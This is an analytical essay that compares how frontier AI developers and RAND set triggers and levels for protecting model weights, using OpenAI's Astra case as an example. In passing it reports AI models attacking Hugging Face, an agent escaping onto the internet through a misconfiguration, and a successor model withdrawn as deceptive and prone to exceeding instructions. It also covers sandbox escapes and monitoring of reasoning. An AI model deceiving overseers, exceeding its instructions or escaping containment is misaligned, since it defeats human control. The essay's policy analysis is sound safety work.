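At the Critical level, OpenAI must have both safeguards and security controls in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The trigger can be either measured capability or OpenAI's forecast that a model will reach the level. The table also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

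OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides and can act without the group, though a board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse the decision. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

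OpenAI must run these tests on every covered model before deployment. It has more discretion over testing during development. If its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, it will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to bring under the framework. The Critical rule can therefore apply during training only if OpenAI has made such a forecast or decided to test the model.

### How the wording on security changed

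OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a clearer deadline for security. Under it, OpenAI scored each model without safeguards and again with them, on a scale from low to critical. The score without safeguards determined how much security the model needed, which is sensible because a thief can remove the safeguards. If a model reached high risk, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security against theft by the time the model reached that level.

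OpenAI forecast when models would develop dangerous abilities because better security takes time to build. A forecast prompted the security work, which had to be finished by the time the model developed the ability. For example, if OpenAI predicted in January that a model would reach high risk on 1 June, and the hardening took four months, work had to begin by 1 February.

The 2023 version also called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's fourfold interval would allow two doublings between tests. The 2025 version sets no fixed interval, and it explicitly uses forecasts to trigger security requirements only at Critical. At High, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross the threshold, but it no longer promises to have the security in place by the time the model crosses it.

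In other respects the later version is stronger. In 2023 OpenAI listed three measures that hardening "might require", among them restricting access to the weights to a short list of named people. In 2025 it listed six groups of practices that it would require for High models:

- a regularly updated analysis of who might attack and how
- several layers of defence, including encryption and separated networks
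- access to systems only as far as a person's job demands, with multi-factor authentication
- checks on software, suppliers and changes to critical infrastructure
- round-the-clock monitoring and simulated attacks
- independent audits, with public summaries of the findings

One requirement became looser, however. The 2023 text listed a strict approval process for access to the weights as a possible measure, while the 2025 text says that access to High models "may require additional approvals".

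OpenAI also lowered its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2023 version, a model reached Critical if it could find and exploit flaws across all software projects, or plan and execute novel attacks. The 2025 version changed the first test from all software projects to many hardened, critical systems. This was a useful correction because hardly any model could ever meet the earlier test literally, and a company would want the strongest protections well before one did.

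On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that matches its practices to new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The risk process in the new document covers released models, and some models in internal use where the danger is that they might evade oversight. This is narrower than the Critical rule, which can apply to a model that nobody has used yet.

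### A vague standard and a missing one

The 2025 controls are mostly familiar good practice, and it is hard to tell how much protection they provide. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the general directions acceptable but judged it impossible to infer a level of security from principles like these. It also criticized the lack of ambitious measures and accountability.

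OpenAI could name the attackers it expects to stop without describing its defences in enough detail to help them. Anthropic named them in its ASL-3 standard, so critics could object when it excluded more insiders from the standard. OpenAI promises in its appendix to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anything from a curious employee to a foreign intelligence service. The independent audits help less than they could, because an auditor can confirm that OpenAI encrypts its weights without being able to say which attackers the encryption is meant to stop.

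The 2025 framework had no security standard above High. OpenAI acknowledged this by ordering a halt until it had written one, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since a standard written years ahead may address the wrong threats. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the original design's separate thresholds for deployment and for further training. But a halt that lasts until the standard exists makes every month of delay in writing it expensive, which gives the company a strong incentive to write a standard it already meets.

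The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If the other developer's protections are very weak, OpenAI can meet that last condition and still leave its weights badly protected.

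### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI was already using Astra for difficult work by the start of August. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026), the company had announced the previous Sunday that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each.

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that Astra might be too dangerous for the controls then in place. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and tests from the preceding few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

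OpenAI introduced stricter security for its more capable models, with isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and continued those that did. It also began using automated monitors to check Astra's reasoning whenever the model used tools to carry out tasks as an agent, including in training and testing.

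Measured capability therefore triggered the new controls, but OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. This follows the same principle as Anthropic's rule that a threshold counts as passed unless it has been ruled out. OpenAI's written procedure is less explicit on this point. It lists three possible outcomes of a review: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or the question needs deeper study. Because OpenAI acted on its doubts, the controls were in place 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion.

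With a forecast, OpenAI might have started the security work sooner. A worked example in the 2023 framework closely resembles this case. In it, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach critical cyber risk within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until it has reduced the risk, and strengthens its security against every attacker who would now want the weights. With Astra, OpenAI announced a result from the past few days and mentioned no earlier forecast. Staff may have made one privately, but according to the public account, OpenAI learned about the danger from a test and then tightened its security.

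By 18 August some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research went first. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, gave no deadline for the rest. She said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took.

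On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently, all in V8, a widely used browser component. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

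In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and its release over those weeks, but did not give a single date when all the paused work resumed.

Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule depends on how one reads the rule. The framework required work to stop until a Critical standard existed, yet some Astra work continued throughout August. OpenAI could argue that the controls of 7 August were that standard, so only work that didn't meet them had to stop. It could also argue that the halt applied only from 1 September, when it determined that the model was Critical. Both readings are defensible, but the first relies on controls that OpenAI described only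 in outline, and under the second the halt would have had almost no effect, since the model was released two days after the determination.

### What is not public about Astra's weights

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about Astra's weights in its three August and September posts beyond the phrase about enhanced protections and encryption. The company did not explain what the enhanced protections added, which copies of the weights they covered, or what had protected the weights before.

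OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, so a stronger successor should have had the High controls during development. But those controls were not designed for a Critical model, and OpenAI evidently thought them insufficient once it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI has not said when Astra first had the dangerous ability. Its public work on mathematics shows only that the model was running at least five days before the new controls, and probably for longer.

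*Path to Astra* identifies two routes to severe harm that OpenAI must cover during development and before deployment: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It does not list theft of the weights separately. A thief might count as a malicious user, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for such users are trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Astra refuses 91.5% of the prohibited cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That improvement helps prevent misuse of the public service but does little to prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

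Theft of Astra's weights would be especially serious because OpenAI considers the model's full cyber abilities too dangerous to offer widely. Those abilities also make the weights harder to guard, since a model that can escape a sandbox and take over an operating system can attack the kinds of barrier that protect a research cluster. OpenAI partly anticipated this in its 2025 framework, which lists the company's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model.

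In OpenAI's favour, improved isolation and monitoring probably also make outside theft harder, and the company has good reason not to publish every detail. But the weaknesses the Financial Times reported in December suggest that OpenAI still had not solved the problem months after Astra went on sale.

### Other pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in 2026, but only the 7 August pause was triggered by a capability threshold. Most of the others followed the Hugging Face incident in July. Astra took no part in that attack, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated.

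The distinction is easy to miss because the pauses overlapped and some affected the same model. OpenAI presented the incident and the Astra finding together as reasons to slow down, while *Path to Astra* says the two-week training pause came after the incident and included some of Astra's training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model often has access to tools and code.

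| What stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model built for long tasks | It behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed | Over before 20 July, when OpenAI reported restoring limited access |
| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited, safer path and cleared other work case by case |
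| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run | Higher requirements for safety and security in the training environment | Until 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August |
| RL training and internal use of the most capable models | An agent got onto the internet in September | Until 1 October |

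The first row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The last row comes from Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which reported that a research model had briefly exploited a misconfiguration. OpenAI restarted the work after adding safeguards and barring internet access during frontier training.

OpenAI reported that these pauses involved expensive engineering work and delays to research, and that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The pauses show that a large developer can interrupt training to improve its defences, but they are weaker evidence about weight security because OpenAI was mainly trying to stop its models from getting out.

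In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor. Citing a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company did so because the model was deceptive and tended to exceed its instructions. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base. The case illustrates a gap in any release trigger, because the duty to protect the weights never begins if a company judges a model too unsafe to sell but keeps its weights.

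### Safety cases for training runs

On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, drawing on Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that the revision would introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, but it had settled on a more demanding principle.

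OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used this method.

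*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. The difference is that OpenAI now wants this argument to be a condition of continuing a training run.

Under the 2025 framework, the strictest requirements apply only after a forecast or a worrying test result. The proposal would instead require a safety case for every frontier RL run, and the developer would have to show that the run was safe enough before proceeding. Failing to detect an ability would then matter less, provided the safety case allowed for the possibility that the tests were wrong.

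OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they may not be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought it would greatly improve on existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By 18 November OpenAI had made some progress towards full implementation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among its new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

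The November account also says that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI then has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through the barriers or contact other agents they are isolated from.

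These measures contain a model, and some also help prevent theft, since an intruder cannot easily send a huge file of weights from a cluster with no route to the internet. But they do little to stop an employee with legitimate access, and they do not necessarily protect copies on the servers that run the model for customers. Singh reported in October that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

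OpenAI defines a safety case broadly, as an evidence-based argument about risk, so one could cover theft by outsiders. However, none of the three headings in the September guidelines (technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents) mentions theft. A safety case that covered theft properly would start with a claim about a particular attacker, for example that a well-funded criminal group could not copy any checkpoint during the training run. The developer would then have to account for every copy, show which people and machines could reach each one, and present the results of realistic attempts to steal them. A claim that included state attackers would need much stronger evidence.

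Even then, a requirement that begins with reinforcement learning would come too late for the checkpoints saved during pretraining. To protect those, OpenAI would have to require the security part of the safety case before pretraining.

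## Google DeepMind's framework and the policies of other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first published its voluntary Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both base weight security on what a model can do, but only Google DeepMind recommends a level on RAND's scale for each dangerous ability, so outsiders can tell roughly which thieves its protection should stop.

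### Which ability calls for which level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, sets critical capability levels (CCLs), each describing the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 (2026) keeps the five levels below and raises the recommended security for three of them.

| Critical capability level | September 2025 | April 2026 |
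|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | SL3 |
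| Can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | SL4 | SL4 |

Google DeepMind added SL2+ to the scale. It extends RAND's second level with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The measures may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, and simulated attacks by advanced hacking groups. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for every level but not its list of concrete measures, so it decides for itself what is enough to reach SL3 or SL4.

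Google DeepMind bases its security recommendation for CBRN risks on who would gain most from the model. It expects these to be groups with modest resources, which are unlikely to be very capable thieves. Like Anthropic's argument for excluding insiders, this reasoning does not cover the case where a thief publishes the weights.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. But the framework has only one cyber level, so a model as capable as OpenAI's Astra would get the same recommendation as one that barely reached that level.

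The two research levels call for stronger security because a thief could use a model at either level to build more powerful ones. Google DeepMind asks for no more than SL3 at the first level because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, and someone who stole the weights would not get those workflows.

### When the recommended level is due

After an assessment finds that a model has reached a CCL, Google DeepMind must judge whether the risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment". It considers two kinds of precaution separately:

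- Deployment mitigations, such as filters and monitoring. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires these only before external deployment. For the research levels it also requires them before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research. (Version 3.0 had "large scale" internal use instead.)
- Security of the weights. This condition has no exemption for internal use or further development.

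The recommended security level is therefore due when Google DeepMind finds that the model has reached the CCL, even if the model has not been released or deployed internally at large scale. This is a measured-capability trigger, and training the model further depends on meeting the recommended level.

The framework's weakness is when it measures capabilities. Google DeepMind commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but it runs its risk process on checkpoints during development only "as appropriate". Version 3.0 of the framework listed the end of a pretraining run as a possible time to test whether a later version of a model had improved, while version 3.1 mentions only the end of post-training runs.

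The hypothetical model from the first section gains a dangerous ability on day 40, enters internal use on day 120 and goes on sale on day 210. If Google DeepMind assessed it only on day 190, the rule would leave the weights below the recommended level for 150 days, including 70 days of internal use. If the company decided never to release the model, it might never run the full assessment.

Google DeepMind tries to reduce this delay by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL, which are meant to warn it when a model might reach the CCL before the next assessment. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on a test, and models usually gain 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 70 gives just enough notice, but not if the next model gains 15 points. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If they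 judge the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it already applies security measures before models reach a CCL. This is probably true, since Google has protected valuable data for decades. But the framework allows the company to wait until a model reaches a CCL before choosing specific measures. Waiting that long is a problem for SL4 if SL4 takes years to build.

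A model reaches the acceleration level only once the company "has been" using it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated as a result. By then, staff must have been using the model for some time, so SL3 will arrive late unless Google DeepMind acts on the alert threshold.

### What it means that the levels are recommendations

The levels in the table are the minimum security that Google DeepMind thinks the whole field should apply. Google DeepMind can satisfy its own rule by reaching the recommended level, by judging that its existing security is adequate for another reason, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Its example of adequate security is protection that matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.

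Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with the words "for example", which left room for other justifications. Version 3.1 removed those words. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as committing the company to a higher security standard for misuse, but this overstates the change because SL2+ is still only a recommendation.

The comparison with other developers could keep everyone's security low. Suppose three companies have models that can automate AI research, and all three protect them at SL2. Each could call its security adequate because it matches the other two, and none would have to build SL4. Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt SL4 and warns that otherwise its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility".

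A good argument for this view is that a thief who wants any model with a certain ability can choose the least protected one, so SL4 security at a single company may only send the thief to a competitor. The argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because no competitor has a substitute for its model. It is also weaker for a thief who already has access to a particular company, such as a bribed employee.

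### Five other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies. Eleven include weight security (all but that of Naver, a South Korean company), but only eight contain conditions for halting development.

Meta and xAI have since replaced the policies that METR compared. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026, and xAI (2026) issued its new framework in June. For Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, this section uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

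| Developer | What starts the security duty | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Executives assign the model a risk threshold; the matching security is due before deployment | "before the model can be considered for deployment" |
| Microsoft | An early test of general ability starts basic protection; a high or critical risk score starts more | "Any model that triggers leading indicator assessment is subject to robust baseline security protection" |
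| Amazon | Amazon finds that the model has reached a critical threshold | "Upon determining that an Amazon model has reached a Critical Capability Threshold" |
| xAI | Nothing; the same protection applies throughout | "has implemented appropriate information security standards" |
| NVIDIA | The model shows frontier-level ability before deployment | "When a model shows capabilities of frontier AI models pre deployment" |

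**Microsoft** has the earliest trigger of the four developers that have one. It runs its leading indicator assessment during pretraining, after pretraining, and again before deployment, so basic protection can start while the model is still training. A model with a high risk score then needs security against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and its weights must be encrypted. For critical models, Microsoft says security practices need more work. It expects to use tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment.

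**Amazon** also tests during training, and its existing security covers checkpoints, which it stores in encrypted form. Staff need a hardware security token to access them. But if a model passes a critical threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon promises only that it "will not deploy the model". METR found no condition for halting development in Amazon's policy, so the company could keep training a model that it considered too dangerous to release.

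**xAI** gives every checkpoint its standard protection from the start, regardless of test results. This avoids the delay of waiting for a capability to be measured, but no particular ability obliges the company to strengthen that protection. At least once a year, xAI reviews its "Security Goal", a document that names the attackers it wants to stop, which now include state-sponsored attackers. Its previous policy claimed that the company's security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor", a narrower aim but a clearer claim about results.

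METR listed no condition for halting development in xAI's previous policy. Under the new policy, xAI will proceed with development only if it considers the risks acceptable. However, xAI commits to a full risk assessment only once a year and keeps discretion over smaller tests in between, so a training run could start and finish between two full assessments.

**NVIDIA** uses general ability as its trigger, so it can restrict access without first showing that a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. It will "initially" limit access to the weights to essential personnel, but does not specify which attackers its "rigorous security protocols" should stop. It also mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", but does not define when that would be. METR did not count NVIDIA among the nine companies whose policies address how often they test.

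**Meta's** rule is harder to classify. Its framework counts internal deployment as deployment, so it may require the security measures before staff use the model or, on a narrower reading, only before release. Meta also writes that it would "deploy or develop" a model that substantially contributes to a catastrophic threat once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". This suggests that development depends on safeguards too, though the wording is less direct than Meta's promise in its earlier framework to "stop development" when it could not reduce a critical risk.

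Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the model reached the high-risk threshold before mitigations. Meta then released the model because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Releasing the model after adding safeguards satisfies a rule about deployment, regardless of how long the weights had been secure. The timing matters even more for models whose weights Meta intends to publish, because weight security is useful only before release.

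The clearest rule in METR's comparison comes from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary safeguards for customers, and "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" if it cannot achieve the necessary security level. Each failure therefore has its own consequence, much as in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The rule still depends on G42 testing the model in time.

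### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with blanks for a developer to fill in. It requires the developer to achieve each level of security "before we develop a model that reaches the threshold". This trigger depends on a forecast and is stricter than the main rules at Google DeepMind and Amazon, which take effect after a finding about an existing model.

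Under the full version of the policy, before training a more powerful model, the developer argues in a safety case that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. The evidence includes test results and scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. An outside organisation must approve the safety case, and the developer must not continue development beyond the point that it allows.

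The developer also repeats its full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops frontier development.

METR's template calls for security against most cybercrime organisations and insiders for a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. For a model that automates AI research, the template calls for security against the highest-priority operations of states, which corresponds to SL5, a level above Google DeepMind's recommendation. For advanced cyberattacks, the developer must first study whether the model could do catastrophic harm, and then consider stronger security.

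These requirements would be excessive for a small company whose models are far behind the best. METR therefore starts with cheaper "Pre-Frontier Measures", which are enough as long as three conditions hold:

1. The model scores below chosen limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. In METR's example, the limits are below the best results of early 2024.
2. It scores below separate limits on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
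3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

Most of these tests are existing benchmarks, which cost far less than experiments with human volunteers or long expert assessments. The developer must also forecast how much computing power it would take to exceed the limits, and share its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. While all three conditions hold, the template requires no special weight security. If any fails, the full policy takes effect immediately.

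Suppose a developer's model scores 35% on a test of laboratory protocols and its limit is 50%. (For comparison, METR cites scores of 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79% for human experts.) If the score rises by 5 percentage points each time training compute doubles, the developer can forecast that it will reach the limit after three doublings, or eight times the compute. It can expect to stay in the cheaper stage with a run four times as large, but it should prepare for the full policy before a run ten times as large. The limit is deliberately cautious, so the developer should still have some time to improve its security before a model becomes dangerous.

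That time may be short if abilities improve faster than forecast. A small developer could go from having almost no special security to being required to stop organised criminals within a single generation of models. METR asks for a published roadmap of security improvements, which would help, but the template lists the roadmap as an accountability measure and sets no minimum pace for the improvements.

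The limits also need updating, as any fixed threshold does, because many developers behind today's frontier could now train models that exceed the best of early 2024. A developer can raise the general limit as the frontier advances, but it has less reason to raise the limits on weapons and cyberattacks, because a model's ability to do harm does not fall when other models improve.

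## RAND's security levels: what they require, cost and take to build

Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend SL4 for certain models, using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale ranks defences by the attackers they should stop. RAND left others to decide which models need which level, and by when. The highest levels may take years to build, so a developer that waits until a model needs one will probably not have it in time.

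### How RAND built the scale

RAND consulted 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government officials who specialise in information security. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and listed 38 methods of stealing weights in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- obtaining employees' passwords and other credentials
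- breaking the system that controls access
- getting around the main defences, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI systems
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
- entering buildings or handling equipment without permission
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, deceiving or threatening people, or placing an agent inside the company

RAND included an attack method if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if its experts gave good reason to believe that attackers had used it secretly or soon would.

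The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, by how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND placed the defence against each method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if a method scores 1 for amateurs and opportunistic hackers but 2 for criminal syndicates, the defence belongs in SL3. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have overlooked them.

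| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
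| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | 8 |

RAND is least confident about SL5, the highest level. It defines the first four levels by what a system can "likely" stop, and SL5 by what someone could plausibly claim it stops. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

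A strong defence in one category does not make up for a weak one in another. If a company has excellent network security but leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief will go to that server. A training run produces many copies of the weights, one for each checkpoint the developer keeps.

### What changes for people who train models

At SL2, everyone on the relevant development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to another server as long as the copy gets the same protection. At SL3, staff cannot make extra copies, and the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and customer use.

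At SL3, even authorised researchers lose direct access to the weights file. They work through software that performs specific tasks without giving them the weights. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one channel that runs inputs through the model and returns the results, and another that passes errors back through it. The machines that hold the weights can't be used for less secure work or shared with other organisations. Sensitive actions may need approval from several people.

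At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store. Confidential computing protects the weights inside the processor while they are being trained or used. The company audits the code in its devices, periodically tests employees' integrity, and vets investors who might use their influence to get access. RAND expects these measures to reduce productivity and convenience much more than those at SL3.

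At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Everyone who goes near the weights is supervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If an important system fails, engineers may have to leave it down rather than plug in an outside device to find the fault.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Restricted interfaces ease the problem by letting hundreds of people use a model without being able to copy it.

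### What RAND leaves open about timing

RAND considered five settings in which a company must protect its models: training, research, internal deployment, public access through a service, and use on another organisation's machines. A developer therefore cannot properly claim SL3 for a model if its checkpoints are stored on a less secure training cluster.

The main text of RAND's report gives no date by which a level must be reached and names no capability that requires one. It also gives no building time for each level, only a warning that some of the measures may take years. RAND writes that the levels do not in themselves imply what security is necessary. Outsiders can therefore tell which attackers a policy that promises "SL4" is meant to address, but the policy still needs to specify what triggers the requirement.

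RAND's report comes closest to setting a trigger when it suggests that developers might in future apply security measures according to a model's assessed risk, or by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Every large pretraining run begins with an unassessed and potentially risky model, so the suggestion, taken literally, would support a trigger at the start of training, although RAND mentions it only as a possibility.

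RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, because the cost rises steeply. If a company has to move up several levels within a few years, however, RAND advises identifying the slowest parts of the higher levels and starting on them immediately, alongside the easier work.

### Where developers stand

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. It also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

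Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk on 30 May about protecting data centres and weights, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 measures and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, but she said this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish the information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at about SL3 in 2026. Neither source puts any company near SL5. Both estimates are rough and come from different people, so comparing them does not show how much progress the industry made in between.

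Some of the missing security measures still need research. RAND called for special devices that would run an AI model while keeping its weights locked inside the hardware. Two years later, in July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed hardware of this general kind as something for researchers to develop, and described protection against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field.

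### The first draft of an SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force has started to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, covers only work with long lead times, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

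The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Thiergart and colleagues intend the draft mainly for a company close to completely automating AI research. They expect such a company's models to create more value through internal research than through sales to customers.

#### The weight enclave

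The draft puts all work with protected models on a network that has no outside connections. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines that hold the weights and do any work that needs them directly, including training. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only code that has passed tests and been digitally signed can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

People can access this network only from shielded rooms with no wireless devices and no windows, except where safety rules require windows. Only staff with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

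The last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who took over the whole channel would need about 231 days to get the file out:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds

At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), the same channel can carry 25,000 tokens of useful output a second, enough for 1,000 AI agents producing 25 tokens a second each. But a company that has automated its research might want to run 50,000 agents. If it raised the limit fifty-fold to fit them, the thief would need less than five days to steal the weights.

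To keep the limit low, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the company could remove the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out only a plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out. Some of RAND's experts had already judged output limits very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, the usefulness of such limits seems to depend on how much output the company needs compared with the size of the weights.

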